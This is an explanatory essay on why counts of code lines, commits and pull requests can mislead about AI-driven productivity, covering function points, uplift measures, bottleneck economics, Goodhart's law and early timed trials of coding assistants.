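# Measuring whether AI is better, and why counts of code and completed tasks can mislead

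## What is counted, and what "better" could mean

Claims that artificial intelligence is improving, or that it makes people more productive, usually rest on something easy to count, such as lines of code, finished tasks or test problems solved. These counts are proxies, which people use because what they care about is hard to measure directly. Most of the evidence concerns software development, where the work leaves automatic records and many programmers now rely on coding agents. These are AI systems that plan, edit and run code over many steps, with or without a person watching.

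*Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, an essay on how companies assess these tools, gives the example of a programmer who replaces 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clear ones that do the same job. The software is better because the next person has less to read and fewer places to look for a fault, yet the line count has dropped by 1,800. The recorded figure depends on how the company counts. It is −1,800 if the company records net change, 200 if it records lines written, and 2,200 if it adds deletions to insertions.

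In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer began asking programmers to report each week how many lines of code they had written, according to *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code* (Shustek, 2010). Bill Atkinson had just reworked part of QuickDraw, the library that drew the screen, making its routines six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. For scale, the QuickDraw source that Apple later released has 17,101 lines. He wrote "-2000" on the form, and a few weeks later the managers stopped asking him to fill it in. The story is a specific anecdote from a colleague, Andy Hertzfeld, and doesn't come from the forms themselves.

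### From an idea to a user

Software reaches users through a series of steps, and nearly every number in the debate about AI and productivity comes from one of them. Somebody decides what the software should do and often records it as a ticket, or issue, in a tracking system. A programmer or an agent writes lines of code and stores them in commits, each a saved change with a description. When the work seems ready, the author opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review. If they accept it, they merge it into the main code. Later, the team packages the merged changes into a release and makes it available. Some people use the release, and it may change something for them.

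Writing code is activity. A release is output, because the team has delivered something. An outcome is a change for the people who use the release. Value is how far the work advances a stated objective, such as profit, use by customers or progress in research. The same release can advance one objective a great deal and another not at all, so value can't be measured until somebody states the objective.

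| Step | Common count | Kind of count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Lines of code; token spend (the metered text that an AI model reads and writes for a user) | Activity | Whether anyone needed the lines |
| Saving | Commits | Activity | Size, quality, and work such as design |
| Proposing | Pull requests opened | Activity | Whether colleagues accept them |
| Merging | Pull requests merged | Activity that colleagues have accepted | Whether the change reaches a user |
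| Releasing | Releases, deployments | Output | Whether anyone wants the release |
| Using | Downloads, active users | Outcome | Whether the use serves the objective |
| Effect | Revenue, customers' time saved | Outcome, and value if it is the stated objective | How much of the change the software caused |

A merged pull request is better evidence than a commit because colleagues have looked at the change and accepted it, but nobody outside the team has the change yet.

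A more basic problem with commits is that the author decides how large they are. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. An engineer could split one change into several commits or squash several into one without altering a line of code, so the researchers checked their results against the number of lines changed. Only 35% of the commits named the issue they belonged to. For the rest, a reader would have had to look beyond the commit message to learn what the work was for.

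Work can also pile up between steps. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of whom also use them. One described a week's commits growing from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and colleagues beginning to give up on reading them. Another described a backlog of pull requests, because people did the work quickly and did not review all of it. Such a company will see its counts rise at every step before review, but can learn little from them about the steps after it.

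### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether AI is making things "better" may be asking whether a model is more capable, whether a person who works with it is more productive, or whether the result is worth more to someone. These questions can have different answers because each needs its own comparison. Suppose a hotel-booking company replaces its coding model with a newer one.

Testers measure capability by giving an old and a new model the same tasks, with the same surrounding software and time limit, and comparing how many each solves. If the new model solves 60 out of 100 and the old one 50, the new one is more capable at those tasks under those conditions, even if nobody at the booking firm has used it. The comparison should also include price, because a model that solves ten more tasks at five times the price is an improvement only for a buyer who needs those ten.

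Measuring a model's effect on productivity means comparing people who work with it to the same people, or similar ones, who work without it. The difference is usually called uplift, the factor by which AI raises speed or value, so readers should check which of the two a figure refers to. The comparison also needs to specify what people use when they work without the model. *Twelve Ways* objects to studies that compare AI with nothing, since programmers without AI tools still have documentation, colleagues and their own knowledge. For the booking firm, the sensible baseline is the old model, because the new one could bring a large uplift over no AI at all and almost none over the old one.

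The result also depends on whose work the comparison covers. If programmers write code 30% faster but the time from ticket to finished feature stays the same, then, as the same essay argues, writing code was not what held the team up. The extra speed may even create work for somebody else. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed complained that individual speed can slow down a whole project team. Agarwal and colleagues asked employees at JetBrains about material from coworkers that they suspected was AI-generated. Of the 299 who answered, 55% had handled some, and they reported losing an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. This figure is rough, because the hours are self-reported and the employees only suspected that the material was AI-generated. Still, an uplift figure that covers only the time of the person producing the work omits these hours, as does a headline figure such as Anthropic's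 eight times as much code per engineer.

The value of a result is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the booking firm builds a loyalty scheme in half the time but no guest signs up, its programmers were more productive but the firm is no better off. Conversely, an engineer might spend two days with an agent on a prototype, see that the idea is hopeless and drop it. That work produces no commit, but it saves the firm from a bad investment. Value also depends on who is judging it. An interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues couldn't put a price on the code and instead used a "swimming-pool metric", which was whether employees had more time to enjoy life outside work. That is a good objective, but a shareholder might choose a different one.

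### Lines of code, and the attempts to replace them

Companies have wanted to measure programmers' productivity for decades, so the problem did not begin with AI. The general formula has never been in much doubt. Allan Albrecht of IBM stated it in a draft guideline of August 1983, *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*, as work-product divided by work-effort. Effort can be measured in hours, but it is harder to decide how to measure the work-product.

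Lines of code were used as the measure of output because they were easy to count. *SW Size Measurement* (1992), the Software Engineering Institute's guidelines for counting them, does not claim that one measure of size is more useful than another. It says that nobody was yet known to have used definitions good enough to settle the question. Where it prefers one measure, ease of use and ease of automation played a major part in the choice.

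Cheapness alone would probably not have kept the measure alive. Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing the older literature, give a better reason, which is that the size of a program goes together with the effort of writing it closely enough to support cost models. Most such models have the form "effort is a function of size", according to *Key Software Metrics*, which cites the COCOMO model of 1981 as typical and calls the approach very simplistic. Clark (2010), in *Building CERs for Acquisition Decision Support*, shows what one of these looks like when fitted to US defence projects:

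$$\text{person-months} = 17.7 \times (\text{thousands of lines})^{0.79}$$

The formula uses "equivalent" lines, which the analyst has adjusted for reused code. It predicts about 109 person-months for a program of 10,000 lines and about 673 for one of 100,000. The fit accounts for 58% of the variation in effort, which is much better than a guess when budgeting a project before it starts. *Familiar Metric Management*, from QSM, a firm that sells cost models, defends lines as the best available stand-in for project work.

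The line count is a poor basis for judging programmers, though. Dividing each project's lines by the effort the formula gives yields about 92 lines per person-month for the smaller project and about 149 for the larger. A manager who ranks the teams this way will put the second about 60% ahead, even though the formula's only input is program size. Budgeting requires a count that tracks effort, but judging programmers requires one that tracks achievement.

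A "line of code" can mean a physical line in a file or a logical statement, and a count may include or exclude comments and blanks. The Software Engineering Institute warned that a plain report of "163,000 source code instructions" could mislead its reader by a factor of three or more. Eighteen years later, Clark still found several counting methods mixed together in the defence data and no counts of deleted code, so a week like Atkinson's would have been hard to record.

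The best-known objection to measuring output in lines of code comes from Edsger Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (EWD1036, December 1988), the written version of a talk about how universities should teach programming. Dijkstra complained that the industry treated programs as devices like any others, to be manufactured by a new sort of craftsman, and that from there it was a small step to measuring programmers in lines per month. He called this a very costly unit because it encourages insipid code. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people gain by raising it. His main point was that if we count lines at all, "we should not regard them as 'lines produced' but as 'lines spent'". This moves lines from the top of Albrecht's fraction to the bottom, because somebody will have to read, test and repair each one.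 A programmer who gets the same result from 200 lines as from 2,000 leaves 1,800 fewer lines to maintain.

That leaves the fraction without a numerator, and Albrecht had already proposed one. In 1979 he published function points, a count of what an application does as its user sees it. According to InformIT's *Function Points*, he thought the method far more practical than counting lines of code. Under the 1983 guideline, an analyst lists the application's inputs, outputs and inquiries, the files it keeps and the files it shares with other applications. The analyst grades each item as simple, average or complex, gives it a weight and adds up the weights. Finally, the analyst adjusts the total for 14 general characteristics, including performance and transaction rate.

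Albrecht wanted a measure that didn't depend on the technology used. A team that moves to a more expressive language, or to a program that generates code, writes fewer lines for the same function, so a count of lines would make it look less productive. He also wanted a measure that non-technical customers could check. By 1983 IBM had applied the method to 191 projects at 17 sites, which totaled 137,000 function points and 830 work-years of effort. The projects contained nine million lines of code, or about 66 lines per point. Albrecht's rules were strict about both parts of the ratio, points and effort. Work of unacceptable quality earned no points, and if a customer's employee helped with the design, that person's hours counted as effort.

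In the opening case, the program with 200 lines has the same inputs and outputs as the one with 2,000, so it earns the same number of function points. The programmer suffers no penalty but gets no credit for the clearer code either. Atkinson's sixfold gain in speed could have affected the count only through the adjustment for performance. A function that no customer opens earns as many points as one that every customer opens daily. Function points measure output more fairly than lines do, but they do not measure outcomes. Counting them also takes an analyst with a worksheet, while counting lines takes a short script, which may be part of why line counts survived. GAO's *Estimating Software Size*, from the US government's audit office, lists both measures.

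Later frameworks use several measures instead of one. DORA, a research programme whose findings became the book *Accelerate* (2018), is best known for four measures of delivery: how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach production, how often a deployment causes a failure and how quickly the team recovers from one. SPACE, which Nicole Forsgren and colleagues proposed in 2021, has five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. On measures like these, the benefit of the 200-line program would appear indirectly, as quicker changes and fewer failures in the months after the rewrite.

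Agarwal and colleagues point out that both frameworks cover outputs, outcomes and processes but leave out the resources that went in. That was reasonable while the main resource was human time, but with agents, the same number of deployments can come from very different combinations of human and machine work. The frameworks don't measure value either. Thomas Zimmermann, who co-wrote SPACE, and his co-authors on the JetBrains study know of no validated measure that links what a team ships to improvements in products and businesses.

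### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property that people use it to measure. Lines of code lack it when a manager uses them to rank programmers. A measure can be accurate and still have weak construct validity. For example, vendors of coding assistants commonly report the acceptance rate, which is the share of the assistant's suggestions that programmers keep. A company can record this rate exactly, but it is a weak measure of whether the suggestions were any good. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* points out that a programmer who accepts a suggestion has judged only that the code looks plausible. Programmers under time pressure also accept more suggestions, including insecure ones. A tight deadline can therefore raise the acceptance rate while the quality of the accepted code falls.

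Whether a number is a valid measure thus depends on what it is used for. As early as 1988, the Software Engineering Institute's teaching module *Software Metrics* criticized the use of the same metric to measure very different properties of software. Lines of code are a fair guide to how much text a reviewer faces, a rough guide to the hours that went into a program written by hand, and a bad guide to what the program is worth.

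One of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had reached much the same view from inside a company. AI-generated code there had grown from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold rise if the projection holds. The interviewee was sure the tool was doing something but could not convert the lines into a sum of money. This person thought the count was still worth watching, "like a canary in a coal mine", because a jump in it ought to get somebody's attention, but that it shouldn't be used to judge anyone's performance.

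## Why a count can rise faster than value

A jump like the one at that company can happen for several reasons that have little to do with value. The same job may now take more code. People may have taken on work that used to be too slow to bother with. The extra code may be waiting for a later stage that has not sped up. Or somebody may be rewarding people for raising the count. All of these can happen in one company at once, and each needs a different correction.

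### The unit changes

This year's line count is comparable with one from three years ago only if a line represents the same amount of work in both. If an AI system writes 20 lines where a programmer would have written 10, the count doubles but the software does the same thing.

There is a little evidence on the size of this effect. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined METR's early 2025 trial, which randomly assigned whether open-source programmers could use AI on each task. Ten programmers finished tasks under both conditions, and their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). The sample is small, the models are long out of date, and some of the extra lines may have been useful. Even so, the correction could be large. If AI inflates line counts by a factor of 1.83, which Kwa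 uses as a "sketchy central estimate", a company that merges eight times as many lines as before has produced the equivalent of only about 4.4 times as many lines written without AI.

Padding is most misleading when a count from before AI is compared with one from after it. Once AI writes nearly all the code in both periods, the padding cancels out if its amount stays constant. Kwa makes this argument about Anthropic's later figures, but adds that the padding may not stay constant, because people who produce code very fast may no longer have time to read it, let alone trim it.

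Some lines of code also matter more than others. A line counts the same whether it is in a script that draws one chart or in code that controls a month-long computation, and AI probably speeds up writing the chart script more. In one of Kwa's models, programmers initially split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. If the number of lines they write then rises eightfold, they are writing low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code less than three times as fast, and the total value of their code rises about sixfold. The speeds depend on an assumed relation between the two kinds of code, so the sixfold figure is only an illustration, but one would expect value to rise less than the number of lines.

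Counting pull requests has the same weakness as counting lines. In a later study, some programmers told METR (2026) that the quality of their finished work on a given task differed when they used AI. A merged pull request may therefore represent better or worse work than it used to, and the count doesn't reflect the difference.

### People take on work that has become cheap

Even if the unit is perfectly stable, the count can mislead because people change what they do when they get a faster tool. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR separates three measures of uplift that are equal only if the mix of tasks stays the same.

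Call the number of tasks of type $j$ that somebody completes $x_j$, and the hours each one takes $t_j$. A superscript 0 means without AI and a superscript 1 means with it. Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI shortens the work people did before they had it:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}$$

Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI:

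$$\text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}$$

Uplift in value compares what the two sets of tasks are worth. This requires an objective function, $u(x)$, which assigns a value to every possible combination of tasks:

$$\text{uplift in value} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}$$

Suppose an engineer with a 40-hour week writes design documents (task A) and builds prototypes (task B). AI halves the time a document takes and cuts the time a prototype takes by a factor of ten. Let the value of a week's work be $\sqrt{A \times B}$, so that the two tasks matter equally and neither is worth anything without the other. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the same function as a special case of a two-task job. The engineer maximizes this value by spending 20 hours on each task, with or without AI.

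| Task | Hours each, without AI | Hours each, with AI | Completed per week, without AI | Completed per week, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: documents | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B: prototypes | 8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 25 |

The old tasks, five documents and two and a half prototypes, took 40 hours without AI and take 10 + 2 = 12 hours with it, so uplift on them is 40/12, or about 3.3. The new tasks take 40 hours with AI and would take 40 + 200 = 240 hours without it, so uplift on them is 6. The value of the week rises from $\sqrt{12.5}$, about 3.5, to $\sqrt{250}$, about 15.8, which is an uplift of about 4.5. A manager who counted only prototypes would report a factor of 10.

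The gain in value falls between the two estimates because the engineer can choose what to produce. Repeating the old week with AI takes 12 hours, but writing fewer documents and building more prototypes yields the same value in 8.9 hours, a saving that the 12-hour figure misses. Repeating the new week without AI would take 240 hours, but the engineer could get the same value in 179 hours by building fewer prototypes and writing more documents, so the 240-hour figure exaggerates what AI has saved.

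The gap between the measures depends on how unevenly AI speeds up different tasks. In METR's example, where AI makes pull requests twice as fast but doesn't speed up documents, uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new tasks. If pull requests instead become five times as fast, the same calculation gives an uplift of 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. If AI made every task faster by the same factor, all three measures would be equal.

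*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical note behind the post, gives the conditions for this ordering. People must know how long each task takes and divide a fixed amount of time to get the most out of their objective. AI must not make any task slower. The objective must also be "homogeneous of degree one", which means that doing twice as much of every task doubles the value. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticized the assumptions about objectives, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. METR's economists replied that the main point holds under broader assumptions. The algebra partly supports their reply. Without homogeneity, uplift in value is no longer a single figure, because the hours AI saves depend on how much value one wants to produce. Uplift on old tasks still understates the uplift in value for someone who wants only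 the old amount of value, and uplift on new tasks still overstates it for someone who wants the new amount.

The assumption that people choose well is more doubtful. METR notes that people act on the uplift they perceive, and that they may use a tool now to be good at it later. Someone who spends a week on a task because they mistakenly think AI helps can have a lower uplift on new tasks than on old ones.

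Measuring inflation raises the same problem, with money in place of hours and groceries in place of tasks. A Laspeyres index, which uses last year's basket of goods, overstates the rise in the cost of living because shoppers switch away from goods that have become expensive. A Paasche index uses this year's basket and understates the rise. In 1924 the economist Alexander Konüs showed that, under suitable assumptions, the true cost-of-living index lies between the two. Uplift on old tasks is one divided by a Laspeyres index of the time tasks take, and uplift on new tasks is one divided by the corresponding Paasche index.

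#### Whose objective?

Old-task and new-task uplift depend only on hours and task counts, so anyone with the engineer's timesheet will get the same two figures. Uplift in value depends on what the person calculating it wants. If the engineer's employer cares only about documents, the week has become twice as valuable, since the engineer now writes ten instead of five. If the employer cares only about prototypes, it has become ten times as valuable. Both figures fall outside the range from 3.3 to 6, which is reliable only for the objective the engineer had in mind when dividing up the week.

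#### Cadillac tasks

The overstatement has no upper limit for tasks that people never did before. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks", and one of the two gives his own experience as an example. He began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a model could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes. He had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the time they would have taken.

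One can roughly estimate this kind of gain by asking how much time the person would have been willing to spend on the task. Suppose an app takes 300 hours to build by hand and 3 hours with an agent, and its owner would have built it only if it took 5 hours or less. Measured by new-task uplift, AI saved 297 hours. But the owner spent 3 hours on something worth 5 hours to them, so the gain is 2 hours. In the note's terms, the value gained is the area under a demand curve, which shows how much of a task people do at each level of time required. New-task uplift replaces that area with a rectangle that is as wide as today's quantity and extends up to the time the task used to take.

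Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, an earlier draft on the same problem, compares it with a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who bought no gold before seems to gain nothing, measured by their old shopping basket. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold objects, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, so their income seems to have doubled. In fact, they have replaced some steel and bronze with gold. Cunningham suspects that much of his own use of AI works like this. A literature review that takes 5 minutes with ChatGPT would have taken 8 hours without it, so his day looks like 16 hours of work, but he wouldn't otherwise have spent the 8 hours.

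Some researchers compare how long AI-assisted work took with an estimate of how long it would have taken by hand. This comparison measures uplift on new tasks, as some of them acknowledge. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats its time-savings factor as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also treats its estimate of engineers' uplift as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

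Using the old mix of tasks does not always fix the problem. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated that the chatbot Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work by wages, and that it cuts the time these tasks take by 80%. That makes the tasks five times as fast, and 0.11 × ln 5 is a little over 0.17. The weights come from the task mix before AI, so the result ought to be a lower bound. But METR thinks it is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from things people asked Claude to do, and people tend to ask for what it does quickly. The calculation then applies that speedup to the whole occupational category, including work that nobody gave to Claude. Windfall Trust doubts that the categories need splitting further, since a chatbot can do a translation or write a memo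 from start to finish. That seems fair for translation but less convincing for memos, because their official category also includes invoices and financial statements, and the time saved on a memo is little evidence of the time saved on those.

### Something else sets the pace

Even if every line does useful work and the mix of tasks hasn't changed, the code still has to pass through other stages, such as review, before anyone can use it. The value of eight times as much code therefore depends on whether more code can make up for a shortage of everything else.

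Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. At an elasticity of zero the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without more wheels. At a very high elasticity either input will do. A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) covers the whole range with one formula. If $q$ is the amount of code, $h$ the amount of other work, and both start at 1, output is

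$$Y = \left[\theta q^{\rho} + (1-\theta) h^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ is the weight of code, here the percentage by which output rises when code rises by 1%, starting from the initial position.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use this function for each step from lines of code to releases, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 from data on programmers' activity. With that elasticity, $\rho$ is −3. Give code and other work equal weight, keep the other work fixed and multiply the code by eight:

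$$Y = \left[0.5 \times 8^{-3} + 0.5\right]^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$$

The term for code has shrunk to 0.5/512, so making more code can barely change the result. With unlimited code, the term disappears and output is $0.5^{-1/3}$, which is also 1.26 to two decimals. Most of the gain comes early, since doubling the code already raises output by a factor of 1.21.

For any elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, the limit is $(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$. At 1 or above there is no limit, and the count becomes a much better guide to value.

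| Elasticity | Output with 8 times the code | Output with 100 times the code | Output with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 3.66 | 30 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 1, the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which with equal weights is the square root in the documents-and-prototypes example. Even at an elasticity of 2, output rises by less than half as much as the count.

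The low-elasticity case is known as the weak-link argument. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the argument to the growth of whole economies. Demirer and colleagues apply it to the steps inside one production process, where the output of each step becomes an input to the next, so the gain shrinks at every step. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25 throughout, eight times the code gives 1.26 times the output after one step, 1.10 after two and 1.05 after three. Most of the gain is lost at the first step. A tool that did nothing for code but raised output at the second step by 10% would help the final product just as much, so where a tool enters the process can matter more than how much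 it raises output there.

The limit also depends on people remaining necessary. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output that needs human review is useless without it, so the reviewer's time is the scarce input. If AI took over the later steps too, the limit would disappear.

#### What people do with the time they save

The 1.26 figure assumes that the amount of other work stays the same. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, since programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more on reviewing it, but the full problem has no neat solution in their model. Kwa solves a simpler version in which one researcher divides a fixed working day between coding and everything else. The researcher moves time to where it is most useful, and we observe only that the amount of code has risen eightfold. If coding took up half the day before AI, output rises by a factor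 of about 2.8. This factor hardly depends on the elasticity, going from 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 2.91 at an elasticity of 2.

Putting an elasticity of 0.25 into Kwa's formulas shows why this appears to contradict the weak-link result. Output rises by a factor of about 2.5, twice the factor with the other work held fixed, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the researcher having more time for other work. But for the amount of code to rise eightfold under these conditions, coding would have to become about 270 times as fast, and the researcher would spend less than 2% of the day on it. It is hard to believe that a researcher whose employer is reporting record amounts of code spends so little time coding.

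The elasticity estimate of 0.25 and the assumption that researchers spend their time well cannot both be right. Kwa trusts the researchers and concludes that the elasticity must be at least 0.5, since anything lower implies absurd working days. Someone who trusts the estimate would conclude that people are writing more code than is good for their output, perhaps because it is quick and enjoyable. Kwa concedes that this is possible and says that others at METR disagree with the conclusions. Records of how programmers divide their days before and after they adopt AI would do much to settle the question.

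The two models also describe different situations. A lone researcher can use the time saved on coding to think about the next experiment. In a company where one team writes the code and another approves it, time saved by the first team does not automatically become available to the second, so the fixed-input result is probably closer to the truth. Kwa's 2.8 also assumes that coding took half the day. At an elasticity of 1, the formula is $8^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of time spent on coding before AI, which gives 1.9 for a researcher who coded for 30% of the day.

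The estimated gain also depends on whether the share of time spent on a task is measured before or after AI arrived. Cunningham calculates the gain from a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of someone's time. If the 10% describes the time before AI, output rises by 8.7% at an elasticity of 0, 17.5% at an elasticity of 1 and 40% at an elasticity of 2. If it describes the time after, the order reverses and the gains are 40%, 17.5% and 8.7%. At an elasticity of 2, someone who now spends 10% of their time on the faster task used to spend only about 2% on it, so most of the time they now spend on it used to go to other work that was nearly as valuable. Applying the "before" formula to survey answers about how much of people's work uses AI today can give an estimate that is wrong by more than a factor of four.

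### Rewarding the count

The effects described so far can occur even in a company where nobody looks at the numbers. Once managers start using a count to judge people, we have another reason to expect it to rise.

The usual reference is Goodhart's law, best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is generally credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audits imposed on British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a narrower claim about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

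Goodhart's version of the law is about a relationship between two things that held while nobody was trying to exploit it, whereas the popular version is about a measure going bad. Over many years, programs with more lines took more effort to write, and useful cost models were built on that relationship. It arose because programmers wrote lines for a reason. A manager who demands more lines removes that reason, so there are no grounds to expect the relationship to survive. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart can't have meant that targets are a bad idea in general, given where he worked. On that reading, a company may set a target for merged pull requests, but it then has to check again what a pull request is worth, because the old data no longer show this.

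The relationship between a count and value can also break down without anyone cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Picking the programmers with the highest counts partly picks those who had an easy month. A relationship that held between 100 and 1,000 lines a week may not hold at 20,000. And if a high number of commits is only a result of good work, pushing programmers to make more commits won't improve the work. Deliberate gaming adds to these problems. For instance, an engineer whose company ranks staff by token spend can climb the list by having an agent reread the same files all night.

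*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how rewards affect honest people. An employee has several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks makes the employee do more of them, but it also draws effort away from the unpaid ones.

Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 reviewing other people's, and value is again the square root of the two multiplied together. The company starts paying a bonus for each merged pull request, and the programmer moves to 32 hours of writing and 8 of reviewing. The company correctly counts 60% more pull requests, all of them genuine, but value falls by 20%, from 20 to 16.

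Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the bonus should be. In simplified notation, the best reward for a unit of measured work, when the company can't measure the other task at all, is

$$b = \frac{B_1 - k B_2}{1 + R}$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. $k$ is the amount of unmeasured effort the employee drops for each extra unit of measured effort. $R$ is a positive number that grows with the noise in the measure and with the employee's dislike of uncertain pay. If programmers drop an hour of review for each extra hour of writing, and the two hours are worth the same, the best bonus is zero. If review is worth more, the formula gives a negative bonus. A plain salary can therefore be best even when the measure is perfectly accurate, because a bonus can draw effort away from work the company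 can't measure. When the tasks support each other, so that more of one makes the other easier, $k$ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

One remedy in their paper is to give easily measured tasks to some employees and hard-to-measure tasks to others. A company could then pay the first group by results without drawing effort away from the other tasks. This may be harder with coding agents, because the person who asks an agent for more output is usually also the one who reviews it.

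### When a count does track value

By the same reasoning, a count is a good guide under four conditions. The unit has to stay stable, so that a line or a pull request represents the same amount of work in both periods. The mix of tasks also has to stay stable. If the number of tasks of every type rises by the same factor, then old-task uplift, new-task uplift and uplift in value all equal that factor, as does the increase in the plain count. Reviewers and users have to be able to absorb the extra work, so that there is no bottleneck later on. Finally, nobody should stand to gain or lose from the count.

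A team that compares two consecutive months with the same agent and the same kind of project may come close to meeting all of these conditions, especially if nobody outside the team sees the figures. A company that has adopted agents and now celebrates its line count probably fails most of them when it compares this year with 2022. In cases between these, a team can sometimes correct for one failure at a time, for example by dividing by an estimate of the padding, but the errors compound as it adds corrections.

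Kwa also makes a positive case for counting output. A measured speedup shows how much faster people write code, but not whether the additional code was worth having. The amount they choose to write is some evidence of that, because sensible people stop when their time is better spent on something else. In the CES model, this makes the amount of code a better basis for estimating total output than the speedup in coding. The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who write code because it is useful, and it would fail if they received a bonus for merged pull requests.

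A count can also understate value. Bill Atkinson's −2,000 lines are the obvious example, and an agent that cleans up an old program will produce more negative counts. Trials that give people the tasks they would have done anyway measure uplift on old tasks and leave out whatever people could gain by changing what they work on. In the 40-hour example, this omission accounts for the difference between 3.3 and 4.5. METR (2026), which surveyed people about speed and value separately, notes that a measure of speed can miss ways AI makes higher-value work possible.

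Work that was impossible before AI is the hardest to measure. If a small charity could never have built its own booking system, the time the system would have taken without AI is infinite, and so is uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks counts the system as zero, because it was not among the old tasks. Zero and infinity are correct bounds, but they are too wide to help the charity. It would have to measure the system's value directly, perhaps by counting how many more people it now serves.

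## How much time AI saves, measured and self-reported

Timing people with and without AI avoids some of the problems with counts, because padded code doesn't matter when researchers measure only how long a defined task takes. Researchers have run such trials with programmers since 2022. In one, the task took less than half as long with AI, and in another, tasks took about a fifth longer with AI. People mostly estimate their own gains to be larger than those found in the recent trials.

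### Early trials

The best-known early figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript, which only had to read a request as text and return the right text, without handling network traffic. The clock started when a participant copied the starting files and stopped when the program first passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing in half an hour or less to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

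Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The paper calls this "55.8% faster", but "faster" can describe either time saved or speed, and finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working 2.3 times as fast. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the result drew a lot of attention and appeared in marketing, although no peer-reviewed venue had published it.

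Since everyone had the same task and the same pass mark, nobody could look more productive by writing more lines or picking easier work. But the task was unlike most programmers' daily work, because there was no existing program to fit into and no colleague to satisfy. Google later timed 96 of its developers on a more realistic task in C++. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) puts the gain at about 21%, though Borg and colleagues note that it was not statistically significant after controlling for the developers' proficiency and familiarity with the task.

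*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments from 2022 and 2023 on 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

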